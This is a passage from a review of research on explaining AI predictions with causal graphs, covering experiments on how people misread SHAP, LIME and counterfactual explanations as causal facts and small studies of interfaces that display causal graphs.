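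Prior beliefs can't be the whole explanation. Kleinberg and Marsh also tested their diagrams on an imaginary dance contest between aliens, which nobody has prior beliefs about. Accuracy was 81.4 per cent with simple diagrams and 62.6 per cent with complex ones, so extra information made choices worse there too. The amount of information isn't a sufficient explanation either, because highlighting, which removed nothing from the diagram, improved choices about real topics.

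The explanation that fits best is that people find it hard to pick out the arrows that matter for a particular choice. Prior beliefs could make this harder by giving them more reasons to consider the wrong arrows. The explanation fits less well with the result for the alien contest, where highlighting did not significantly improve accuracy (62.0 per cent with it and 56.2 per cent without).

### Choosing between treatments that all work

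In *Treating symptoms or root causes*, Müller (2026) objects that these tasks were not a fair test of detailed diagrams. Participants mostly had to find the variable that matched a sensible answer, and the other answers were often implausible. They did not need to know how a cause produced its effect, so further detail could only hinder them. Jay's question fits this criticism well, since one wrong answer was to tell his wife that the business required the family to make sacrifices. Daniel's question, which Müller uses as an example, fits it less well because skipping the commercials was meant to be a serious alternative.

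To meet this objection, Müller designed an experiment on trimming horses' hooves, a subject new to all the participants. If the front wall of a hoof grows too long, it acts as a lever and tears neighbouring parts of the hoof apart. Bacteria then infect the cracks and cause a disease called thrush. Shortening the wall stops the tearing. Disinfecting the cracks treats only the symptom, so the thrush returns within days.

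The 47 participants watched a 12-minute video about hooves and then considered five problems of this kind, each with six possible treatments:

- One treated only the symptom.
- Two acted on a root cause close to the problem. One of these had a harmful side effect, but participants had no way of knowing this.
- One acted on an earlier root cause in a different part of the hoof.
- One had no effect on the problem.
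- One made the problem worse.

Participants saw a different amount of causal information for each problem, ranging from only the names of the treatments to each treatment's full chain of effects, highlighted in a diagram of 18 to 20 variables. They rated every treatment from −5 to 5 and chose the one they thought best. The table shows how many participants chose each type of treatment.

| Information shown | Symptom | Nearby root cause | Earlier root cause | No effect or harmful |
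|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of treatment only | 25 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether it helps | 18 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Main mechanism | 22 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Full chain of steps | 22 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Full chain in a larger diagram | 22 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

People who saw the mechanisms did not turn away from treating symptoms, contrary to Müller's expectation. Treating the symptom was the most popular single treatment whatever information people had, and it was least popular when they learned only whether each treatment helped. More people chose the earlier root cause when they saw the mechanisms, but correspondingly fewer chose the nearby ones. Müller did not test these differences for significance, and with 47 people some could be due to chance.

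The ratings followed a similar pattern. Learning that a treatment worked changed people's opinions far more than learning how it worked. The average rating of the treatment for the earlier root cause rose from −0.4 to 3.4 once people knew that it helped, and adding the mechanisms left it between 3.3 and 3.5. The symptom treatment averaged 3.2 when people saw only its name, and between 3.6 and 4.1 when they had any causal information.

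The detailed chains did have one benefit. When people knew only whether each treatment helped, they rated the earlier root cause significantly below the other helpful treatments. This difference disappeared with the full chains, but partly because the ratings of the nearby root causes fell, from about 4.0 to between 3.1 and 3.5 in the largest diagram.

Some participants said afterwards that they had mainly checked whether the diagram showed a treatment helping or harming. Others preferred the one-step treatment because it seemed most closely connected to the problem. People given a causal graph of a loan decision might also look only for an arrow to "approved", without following the path that leads there.

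The experiment answers the objection that the detail in earlier tasks was useless, and it suggests that even useful detail has only small effects. It can't show how people combine such detail with existing beliefs, because the participants had almost no beliefs about hooves. They also saw each level of information with only one problem, so the results may depend partly on how a few particular treatments looked.

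### When the right answer is open to dispute

The people who chose to treat the symptom may not have been wrong. Participants rated how suitable a treatment was for solving the problem, on a scale whose wording didn't specify whether the solution should last. Müller acknowledges that disinfecting thrush may be necessary even if it isn't enough. The participants also knew that the horse had thrush, but nobody had told them that its hoof wall was in fact too long.

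A long causal chain also has more places where it can fail. In one of the imaginary puzzles from Zheng and colleagues, aliens can plant thoughts in each other's minds, and each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success. Vop influences Ker, and Ker influences Ogg. A thought put into Ker's mind reaches Ogg 90 per cent of the time, but one put into Vop's mind reaches Ogg only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore counted Ker, the direct cause, as the correct answer. If each step in a hoof were equally reliable, a chain of seven steps would succeed less than half the time. Someone who applied the same reasoning to the hoof would have a good argument for the disinfectant.

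Some of the questions about real life have debatable answers too. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues asked what Robert, whose mother has diabetes, should do to reduce his own risk. They counted taking medication for his high blood pressure as the correct answer. The main alternative was to walk instead of driving twice a month, which is too little exercise to do much good. But high blood pressure and diabetes share causes, such as excess weight, so someone who understands confounding might doubt that treating high blood pressure would prevent diabetes.

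Another question was about Amy, who has diabetes and feels hot and shaky, with blurred vision, after a long run followed by a big breakfast. The correct answer was that she should drink a can of ordinary soda, because her blood sugar was low. A participant could reasonably think the breakfast had already raised it.

If the answers are debatable, a fall in accuracy may partly mean that the diagram led people to a different but defensible choice. Kleinberg and Marsh found that people's scores on the diabetes quiz had no relationship with how many of the diabetes decisions they got right (r = −0.05), which adds to this concern. Either the decisions required little knowledge of the disease, or people who knew more about it did not always prefer the researchers' answers.

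This can't explain all the results. The harm was clearest in the question about controlling weight, where few people would defend a weekly half-hour walk as better than a healthy diet. The imaginary puzzles also had definite answers, and people still did worse with complex diagrams than with simple ones.

Experiments with a learned system could avoid much of the problem, because researchers can check people's answers against the system's output. They could show people a causal graph of the loan decision, ask them what the applicant should do, and enter the resulting salary and balance into the classifier. Saving another $5,000 would reverse the refusal and saving $3,000 would not, regardless of what anyone believes about money.

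## Evidence that people mistake explanations of predictions for facts about the world

A refused applicant could pass such a test and still form a false belief about the world. After learning that another $5,000 in the bank would reverse the decision, the applicant might conclude that savings make people repay their loans. The explanation covers only the system's output, not whether people repay. The conclusion may be true, but checking it would require data on repayment rather than a better explanation of the classifier.

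### Bug reports and subscription renewals

SHAP's documentation includes an article warning about this mistake, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, 2021), which Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, helped write. In its example, a company trains a model to predict which subscribers will renew, and the SHAP scores make it look as though reporting bugs leads subscribers to renew. This happens because heavy users report more bugs and are also more likely to renew.

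This can be misleading. Suppose the company has 1,000 customers, half of them heavy users. In each half, customers who reported a bug are 10 percentage points less likely to renew, because the bug annoyed them.

| | Heavy users who renew | Light users who renew | All customers who renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a bug | 85% of 400 | 45% of 100 | 77% of 500 |
| Did not report one | 95% of 100 | 55% of 400 | 63% of 500 |

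Most customers who reported a bug are heavy users, so as a group they renew more often. A model whose only input is bug reports would give them a 77 per cent chance of renewing, compared with an average of 70 per cent, and the SHAP score for a bug report would be +7 points. That score describes the model correctly, but a manager who took it for the effect of bugs on renewals might leave the bugs unfixed and lose customers.

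Adding usage to the inputs helps if the company records it. With marginal filling, a bug report would then score −5 points. With conditional filling, a heavy user's bug report would still score +2.5, because it gets some of the credit for heavy use. If the real common cause is how much a customer needs the software, the company probably has no record of it.

### Recommending an office plant

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether lay people mistake explanations of an AI's predictions for facts about the world. They had reason to expect this because people often use counterfactuals to judge causes. In an earlier experiment they describe, a runner with a sprained ankle took a painkiller that causes fatigue, and lost the race. People blamed the painkiller more when an alternative painkiller didn't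 have this side effect than when the alternative also caused fatigue. A counterfactual explanation of a prediction encourages the same kind of comparison, even if the AI has learned only correlations.

In the first experiment, 93 people advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine features one at a time. Having an advanced degree, such as a master's, and working in the private or public sector plausibly affect pay. An office plant and a smart watch have no obvious connection with pay. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two features were hours of sleep and going skiing several times a year.

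The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- The control group read nothing about AI.
- The prediction group read that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000, which was close to the British median.
- The explanation group also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

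For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees who had it to earn more, and how confident they were. They then rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way of raising his salary. The first rating measures a belief about prediction, while the recommendation measures a causal belief, since buying a desk plant would help Tom only if having one affects pay, even if well-paid people tend to have them.

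| Groups compared | Difference in how well features predict salary | Difference in recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | Significant (p = 0.03) | Not significant (p = 0.74) |
| Control and explanation | Significant (p = 0.002) | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Prediction and explanation | Not significant (p = 0.36) | Significant (p < 0.001) |

People who read the counterfactual explanations were more willing to recommend acting on the features than people in the other two groups. But they did not consider the features significantly better predictors than did people who had seen only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations specifically changed causal beliefs. They found no significant effect for the degree and the sector, which people already recommended strongly. The effect came from the other seven features, including the ones that make poor advice.

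The effect was small by the researchers' measure. People resisted the bad advice less but did not embrace it, since recommendations for things like plants and penthouses were generally low in every group.

The explanation group's extra information about the features' importance, rather than the counterfactual wording, may also explain the result. The prediction group read that they didn't know how much each feature affected the AI's prediction, while the explanation group learned that changing any one feature would have reversed it. If this difference fully explained the result, the explanation group's ratings of the features as predictors should have risen too, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate rise.

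The AI was imaginary, and few real systems would change their prediction because of a plant. Every explanation also pointed towards a higher salary, so some participants may simply have followed the suggestion. Because no group saw feature attributions, the results can't show whether counterfactuals are more misleading than SHAP scores.

### Changed beliefs about borrowers and apartments

Feature attributions can also change what people believe about a subject, as Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found in *Expl(AI)ned*. In their first study, 607 lay people played an investment game. In each round they had 10 units of money and saw ten characteristics of a borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the borrower had older siblings. If they invested, they received 20 units if the borrower repaid them and nothing if the borrower kept everything. The borrowers were real people who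 had made their choices in an earlier study.

Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers alone. They then made 20 decisions with an AI's predictions, and one group also saw LIME scores for each characteristic. Finally, everyone decided about the first ten borrowers again, without help and without being told that these were the same people. The table shows how often participants made the choice that earned them more.

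| Group | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and LIME scores | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

People who saw the LIME scores did significantly worse than the other group, both while they had the scores and afterwards. While they had the scores, most of the difference came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. The scores showed that competitiveness lowered the predicted chance of repayment, which participants already suspected. The AI's predictions took this into account, but people with LIME scores seem to have counted it a second time, overruling 46.5 per cent of the favourable predictions about these borrowers, compared with 21.2 per cent in the other group.

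The scores had a lasting effect only where they agreed with what people already thought. In the final stage, participants gave competitiveness more than twice as much weight as they had at the start, and patience about 60 per cent more. At the start they had relied most on agreeableness, which the LIME scores showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the scores were on the screen, then went back to relying on it. Predictions without scores had no significant lasting effect on how people weighed any characteristic.

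The second study tested the effect of SHAP scores on 153 people who worked in the German property industry. They estimated prices per square metre for apartments that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), balcony, and the district's share of Green voters. Before and after the main task, they stated how much each feature added to the price. Those who saw SHAP scores changed these figures by €299 on average, compared with about €166 for those who saw only predictions or had no AI. Their new beliefs followed the scores about 50 per cent more closely when the scores matched their earlier beliefs about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. For beliefs they had held confidently, the scores had about three times as much influence when the direction matched as when it did not.

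The experts then priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market.

| Share of Green voters in the district | No AI | Predictions only | Predictions and SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €650 and a low share took off about €610. Experts who saw these SHAP scores priced the two kinds of district in Chemnitz almost €3,000 apart, more than twice the gap in the explanations. However, each expert gave only one Chemnitz price, and the difference for districts with many Green voters was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1). Seeing the scores did not make the experts' Chemnitz prices significantly less accurate.

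These studies are strong evidence that explanations can change beliefs about a subject, even among people who know it well. They are weaker evidence that people mistake correlations for causes. Someone can sensibly use the share of Green voters to predict a price without believing that Green voters make apartments expensive. Neither study examined what would happen if somebody changed a feature. Still, the Chemnitz example shows that the distinction between correlation and cause matters even for prediction. An expert who saw Green voters as a sign of something else about a Frankfurt district would have had a reason to ask whether the same was true in Chemnitz.

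Bauer and colleagues worry that explanations could strengthen prejudice. If some recruiters already believe that women are less productive, an explanation that lists being female as a factor against an applicant could reinforce this belief, while other recruiters ignore the explanation. The researchers did not test this, but it would fit the pattern in both studies.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

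In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

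One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model. It showed, for example, whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk. The correct response to a statement that raising body mass index and insulin would increase the risk was therefore that this could not be inferred from the chart.

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
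|---|---|
| Map of predictions for two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. Those shown counterfactuals did best, but they got only 39 per cent right, slightly better than guessing among the three answers. People shown the other three explanations did significantly worse. The bar chart and the map were the easiest to understand, but people were more likely to read too much into them than into counterfactuals. People who did well on the statements that the explanations settled were no better at recognising those left open.

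People who were right were more confident than people who were wrong on the settled statements, but less confident on the open ones. The difference on the open statements was significant for the bar chart and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

Part of the result may reflect a reluctance to choose "cannot infer", just as few people chose "I don't know" when they predicted what the StarCraft agent would do. Participants may also have relied on what they knew about health. Someone who has heard that excess weight raises the risk of diabetes might assume that the model works the same way. They would then be using a belief about the world to fill a gap in the explanation of a model, which is the reverse of the mistake with the office plant. Participants were asked only about models, so the study can't show how often people mistake an explanation of a model for a fact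 about the world. But it does suggest that people who misread an explanation may not feel the doubt that would make them check.

### Misreadings in published research

Researchers make similar mistakes in print. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that they say have appeared in applied papers:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.
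- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They consider all three statements unsupported without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This is too strict for the first, which marginal scores can support because anyone can change a program's inputs. The second is a plain misreading. In the loan example, salary has a marginal score of 15,000, but adding a dollar of salary on the form raises the sum by one. The third is the only statement about the world and the most likely to mislead a reader who wants to know what to change.

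Sarpong and Commey don't name or count the papers, but *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) audited 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They came mainly from business research, and 94 per cent used SHAP. About three quarters interpreted the direction of the scores, and nearly all interpreted their size. The audit classified 42.5 per cent of the papers as making problematic interpretations. For example, it criticises the statement that positive SHAP values show a "facilitative effect" on the outcome.

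This is the best evidence that the mistake is common among professionals, but the 42.5 per cent covers any use of the scores to draw conclusions about the data, not only causal claims. Some of the audit's examples are about which people are more likely to have an outcome, without saying why. A finer audit could grade each claim separately. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot that did this for 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of neural networks. The pilot compared the wording of each claim with the strength of the method, using Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactual. A language model helped with the grading, and the researchers set up checks of 43 claims against the original papers.

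Medical papers vary in how they present SHAP results, though a few examples can't show what is typical. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, about calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, puts a warning in the caption of its SHAP chart, where a hurried reader is likely to see it. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, about bleeding in the brain, states that SHAP does not infer causality, but the statement appears under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis", in a passage that also describes a graph of possible causal pathways.

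A third paper, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. It warns that a high SHAP score for a feature such as embryo quality is not evidence that changing that feature would change the chance of a birth. It also recommends using SHAP explanations to counsel patients, but patients who hear them in a clinic will probably never read the warning.

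Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that every study using feature attributions should report. The items include the exact output that the scores explain, the method of filling in missing inputs, and tests of whether the scores match the model. For the last item, researchers state which of a list of known problems, including causal misreading, could affect their study. The checklist would make many errors easier to spot, but it does not cover how researchers word their conclusions. Even Sarpong and Commey's own sample report for a credit model mentions correlated features under the last item but not causal misreading.

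### What a warning changed

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment tested a warning on 271 people. It used the same three groups as the first, but half of each group also saw the warning. In the explanation group, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature which correlates with a higher salary may not cause it, and that the explanations were also about these correlations. Participants saw the warning on a separate page and again before they answered the questions.

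Without the note, the explanations again made people readier to recommend acting on the features than the prediction alone did (p = 0.02). With the note, people who saw the explanations were significantly less ready to recommend this (p = 0.01), and they no longer differed significantly from people who saw only the prediction.

Even with the warning, people who saw the explanations were significantly more willing to recommend the features than people in either control group. In this experiment, unlike the first, people who saw only the prediction were also more willing to recommend the features than the control group, and adding the warning to the prediction made no significant difference. The warning therefore seems to have removed the extra effect of the explanations, but not the effect of learning that an AI used these features.

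The note also seems to have lowered recommendations for almost every feature, whether or not it plausibly affects pay. One would expect this, because a general warning doesn't identify which correlations are causal. It could make someone more sceptical of the office plant and also of getting a master's degree, which may well be good advice.

The experiment tested the warning under favourable conditions. Participants saw it repeatedly, right before a question about the mistake it described, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. A bank customer who sees a similar sentence once, at the bottom of a letter, may not remember it when deciding what to do. The experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts.

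### Wording and causal graphs

Accurate wording did not prevent the mistake in these experiments. People were told that the AI "would have predicted" a higher salary, not that Tom would have earned one, and they still became more willing to recommend the plant. An explanation that gives the direction of the relationship, such as "the AI treats a penthouse as a sign of a high salary", might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

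A developer could also leave out of the explanation every feature that does not cause the outcome. This would suit someone who wants advice, but someone who wants to contest a decision would not see everything the system relies on.

Supplying a causal graph addresses the problem more directly than a general warning because it separates the penthouse from the master's degree. But a wrong graph can still lead to a wrong answer. In the subscription example, a graph in which usage affects both bug reports and renewals leads to the right answer. The company compares heavy users with heavy users and light users with light users, and finds that a bug lowers the renewal rate by 10 points. If the graph leaves out usage, the estimated effect of a bug report is 77 − 63 = +14 points. The estimate is also +14 if someone draws the arrow from bug reports to usage, perhaps because they believe that contacting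 support makes customers use the software more. The renewal figures fit all three graphs equally well.

A wrong graph could do more harm than no graph, because the manager would have a number labelled as a causal effect and less reason to doubt it. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, for example, describes Shapley values as a well-established way of quantifying causal effects. That holds only if the causal model behind the scores is right. The paper adds that the scores don't necessarily predict the result of treatment. An operation to rotate a patient's thigh bone may change several things, and the patient may adjust how they walk to compensate.

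A correct graph doesn't fully solve the problem either, since people given correct diagrams of body weight or retirement savings often made worse choices. The company's safest course would be to fix bugs early for a random half of its customers and see whether they renew more often than the other half.

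## Small studies of interfaces that show causal graphs

A causal graph can show a manager that heavy use causes both bug reports and renewals, but only if the manager can read it. Designers have built several interfaces that present causal graphs, and mostly test them by watching or interviewing a few users.

### A predictor that is itself a causal graph

*Outcome-Explorer* uses a structural causal model to make predictions, so the graph on the screen is the predictor itself. Most explanation methods instead describe a finished model from outside. An expert runs a causal discovery algorithm on a dataset and corrects the arrows by hand, and the program then estimates a weight for each arrow. Other people can then turn a knob on each variable and watch the predicted outcome change.

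One of its graphs predicts the median house price in a district. In part of this graph, industry affects property tax, and property tax affects the price. Suppose, with invented weights, that each extra unit of industry raises the tax by 0.6 units, and each extra unit of tax lowers the price by 0.5 units. If the user adds one unit of industry without setting the tax, the program calculates that the tax rises by 0.6 and the price falls by 0.3. If the user sets the tax by hand, which is an intervention, extra industry no longer changes the price along this path. The interface blurs the arrows into the tax to show that they are off until the user clears the value.

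This design could mislead someone who enters everything they know. Suppose the refused loan applicant enters a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 in such a tool. Entering the balance turns off the arrow from salary to balance, so the tool shows that they need a salary of $100,000. If they delete the balance entry, the tool estimates the balance from the salary alone, ignoring the applicant's noise term of 2,500, and the answer becomes $90,000. The correct answer is $85,000, but the tool can't give it because it doesn't infer noise terms from the facts of the case.

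Before building the interface, the designers interviewed ten non-experts who knew online services such as credit card approval. Eight described repeatedly changing their inputs to get a better decision, which amounts to asking "what if?", and eight had wondered why a friend got a different decision, which is a contrastive question. The designers therefore put two knobs on each variable so that people can compare two cases side by side. They also added a meter showing how common a combination of values is in the data, because a user could otherwise reach a good price with a house that is unlikely to exist.

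Three researchers in explainable AI and related fields then built graphs with the tool and commented as they worked. One thought the interactive graph alone should be enough for non-experts to understand the model. The three also recommended disclaimers, because an arrow may hold for one task or field but not in general.

### The same model with a graph or with SHAP

The designers tested the first of these opinions on 18 volunteers aged 19 to 35 with no expertise in machine learning. Each person used two interfaces. One showed only the interactive graph, and the other had input boxes and two SHAP charts. The same causal model made the predictions in both, so only the displays differed. In one task, participants started with a $35,000 house and had to lower its price to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible.

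| Average per person | SHAP | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables that had no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Rating for understanding the model (out of 7) | 4.34 | 6.11 |
| Rating for ease of use (out of 7) | 5.08 | 5.96 |

With the graph, participants made 47 per cent fewer changes to variables that had no effect, a significant difference. The SHAP charts gave these variables a score of zero, but participants kept changing them. Some thought the variables might start to matter later or might work through other variables. This is a reasonable guess about real houses, but the blurred arrows showed that it was wrong for the model in its current state.

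The interfaces did not differ significantly in total changes, time or trust. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves about seven changes to useful variables with either interface, so the graph seems to have helped people avoid some useless changes but not choose better among the rest. The blurring may have been what helped, in which case an ordinary form could achieve the same by greying out boxes that have no effect. Such boxes exist in this design because users can override a variable that the model would otherwise calculate. An ordinary credit classifier might have few of them.

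One participant, a college student, said afterwards, "I now have a much better understanding of housing prices." The study measured how people changed the model's output and did not test whether they understood housing prices better. The student had drawn a conclusion about actual prices, much as people did with the office plant.

### Graphs of a game agent

*CausalXRL* explains agents that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and fight on a 16-by-16 grid. The game encodes each position as 6,912 numbers. Experts replaced these with a short list of counts, such as the number of allied workers or enemy barracks.

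The method estimates its arrows from recorded games, whereas researchers had to draw the arrows of action influence models by hand. For each pair of counts, it fits a sum of many small regression trees, which are decision trees that output a number. Together the trees predict how much one count will change, given the other count and all the rest. The method then compares two predictions:

effect = f(count one standard deviation above average, rest) − f(count at average, rest)

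The global graph summarises all the recorded games. It includes an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated effects are on the same side of zero. A local model repeats the calculation for one moment in a game and labels each arrow with the size of its effect. In one local model, barracks increased the agent's ranged units, which reduced the enemy's heavy units. The agent then built a ranged unit that destroyed a heavy one.

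These effects are causal only if the counts include every common cause, but they omit the units' positions, which probably affect both what a player builds and what it loses. The method can also miss real causes, so a missing arrow is not evidence of no effect. When the researchers made the test for an arrow stricter, moving from a 90 to a 95 per cent interval, the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units disappeared, although barracks produce heavy units under the rules of the game.

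To measure fidelity, the researchers added the agent's actions to the graph and predicted each action from its direct causes. They compared these predictions with those of two simpler models that used all the variables.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
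| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The method did best in three of the four environments. It took half a second to estimate the MicroRTS-Lite graph, compared with 21 seconds for the PC algorithm. However, the test included only situations where the graph contained a cause for the action. A variable that merely correlates with an action can also predict it well. The researchers describe the graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning.

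### Eight experienced players

The researchers then showed the graphs to eight people they call experts in strategy games. The participants had played such games for more than seven years and over 1,000 hours on average. Before they began, they learned the rules of MicroRTS and the basics of causality, and all passed a quiz.

Each of the eight players answered one prediction question with a local model and another with SHAP values. All eight were right with the local model, and four with SHAP. The result is promising, but only four players did better with one display than with the other, and an exact test on those four gives p = 0.125. One question asked which allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a player could probably read the answer directly from the arrows.

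| Average rating out of 5 | Global graph | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Helped them understand the agents | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

The local models' average rating for understanding was higher by only 0.125, which is a difference of one point from one of the eight players. The gap for sufficient information is larger, at five points in total, probably because the global graph does not show whether an effect is positive or negative, or how strong it is. One player accepted that an average sign could be misleading but thought users might still want an overall impression.

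The same player was at first confused by a local model in which heavy and ranged units each reduced the other. The player understood once the experimenter explained the trade-off: building more of one leaves less for the other. Someone using the interface at home would have no experimenter to explain such a loop.

High ratings from these players are weak evidence of how lay users would respond. Someone with 1,000 hours of experience already knows what barracks are for, can fill in a missing sign and will notice an arrow that makes no sense, while a loan applicant who has seen one credit decision can't do any of these things. The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood, and in larger experiments that feeling was a poor guide to how well people could predict what a system would do.

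### Turning a graph into words

Text can state whether a cause raises or lowers its effect, which an arrow alone doesn't show. Much of the work on such text concerns Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The arrows often stand for causes but don't have to. When a user enters a fact, the network updates the probabilities of the other variables, both along the arrows and against them.

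*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that finds the separate paths from the known facts to the variable in question and describes the strongest ones. In one example, a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. The text first explains that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" more likely, and then that the absence of tuberculosis points to lung cancer. The method uses "causes" for a step along an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against one. The distinction is useful because an abnormal X-ray is a sign of cancer, not a cause of it.

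The text also describes the strength of each step, using "strongly" when the logarithm of the odds changes by more than 1. With natural logarithms, a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would qualify, so a patient who read that cancer had become "strongly more likely" might imagine a much higher risk. The method only approximates the network's own calculation. Across seven networks, its probabilities were off by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and it tended to overstate the strength of the evidence.

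In a small test, 21 people with backgrounds in computing or engineering gave this method 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand the prediction. They gave 3.15 to an earlier method and 3.24 to a plain statement of how the probability had changed.

A larger study tried the method on people without this background. For *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín recruited 124 people online, taught them the basics and gave them a quiz. About 84 per cent could tell from a diagram that smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse, but only 65 per cent could pick out an example of a node, and 16 people chose an arrow. The researchers removed 25 people for low quiz scores and 11 others for reasons such as rushing. The remaining 88 had already shown that they could follow the introduction.

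Each participant considered one car accident. In one version, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Participants first saw this prediction without an explanation, then with two paths described in words and marked on the graph.

Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that it significantly improved understanding and trust, but the study can't show this because every participant saw the explanation and rated different statements before and after it. Participants also didn't have to predict what the network would do with other facts.

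The written comments are more useful. Some participants noticed that the text for one path described the evidence as "weakly" raising the chance of severe damage, while the graph showed a large increase. Both were correct, because the text covered one path and the graph showed the effect of all the facts together. Others asked where the starting probabilities came from, or why a path left out a fact they thought important. Several wanted to change the facts and see what happened.

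### Stories from language models

Templates produce stiff sentences, so some researchers use language models to write the text. A language model may then add a cause that isn't in the graph. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring*, try to prevent this by keeping the calculation and the writing apart. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, works in this order:

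- A program carries out the intervention and updates only the variables downstream of it.
- It records every arrow, sign and value in a list of facts.
- A language model writes a text from the list, which it can't change.
- Fixed rules check the text for wrong numbers, reversed directions, missing facts and unsupported causal claims.
- A person reads the result.

The researchers used the system to compare text that described the variables directly with text that told a story with invented characters. They randomly assigned 240 people to read one of the two alongside the same graphs, and asked them six questions about private tutoring and interest rates. Readers of the story answered 91.5 per cent correctly, compared with 87.9 per cent for readers of the direct text. The main analysis found no significant difference (p = 0.57), but a secondary analysis found one (p = 0.042). About three quarters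 of participants answered every question correctly, which left little room for improvement.

The story's clearest advantage was on questions about total effects, though there were only two of these. For example, tutoring raises test scores partly by changing how much students study alone, so comparing only students who study equally long misses part of tutoring's effect. A story that follows a student from tutoring to self-study to the test may make this easier to see. No group saw a graph without text, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either text was better than none. The graphs were teaching examples and did not explain a learned system.

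Deng and colleagues then watched and interviewed 24 other people who could switch freely between an interactive graph and both texts. All 24 used the graph or its values to work out what was connected to what. Twenty used the direct text to check details, often because an arrow didn't show whether an effect was positive or negative. Stories helped with unfamiliar subjects, and one participant understood from them why rice plants with a larger leaf area are more likely to fall over. But seven found the characters and plot distracting, and 22 complained about problems such as length or jargon.

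Other projects check the text in different ways. In *CausalDS* (2026), which builds test problems for AI data analysts, a language model writes a story from a graph, and an auditor flags any direct causal claim that the story adds. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) tests the text under intervention. Its system identifies emotions from facial movements and explains its answer. Switching off a movement that the graph treats as a cause should change both the answer and the explanation, while switching off an irrelevant one should change neither. This is a better test of fidelity than comparing the text with the graph, but a simple classifier replaced the language model in the main experiments, so the results provide little evidence about the written explanations.

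None of these checks can detect a wrong graph, such as the one in which a good diet harmed Hans's health.

### Choosing what to show

Designers have to decide whether to show the whole graph or one path. A single path is easier to follow, and in earlier experiments people often made worse choices when a diagram contained more than they needed. But a single path can leave out evidence that points the other way. In the car accident, the brakes suggested a mild accident and the medical costs a severe one, so a reader who saw only one of these would not understand the prediction. Showing the strongest path in each direction, with the combined result, might be a good compromise, though none of these studies tested it.

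Pictures and text seem to work best together. People in several of the studies used the graph to find connections and the text to learn what they meant. A plus or minus sign on each arrow would replace some of this text. In the interviews by Deng and colleagues, 21 of 24 people liked the idea of a short explanation that they could expand or adjust, but they were asked about an ideal system and had not tried one.

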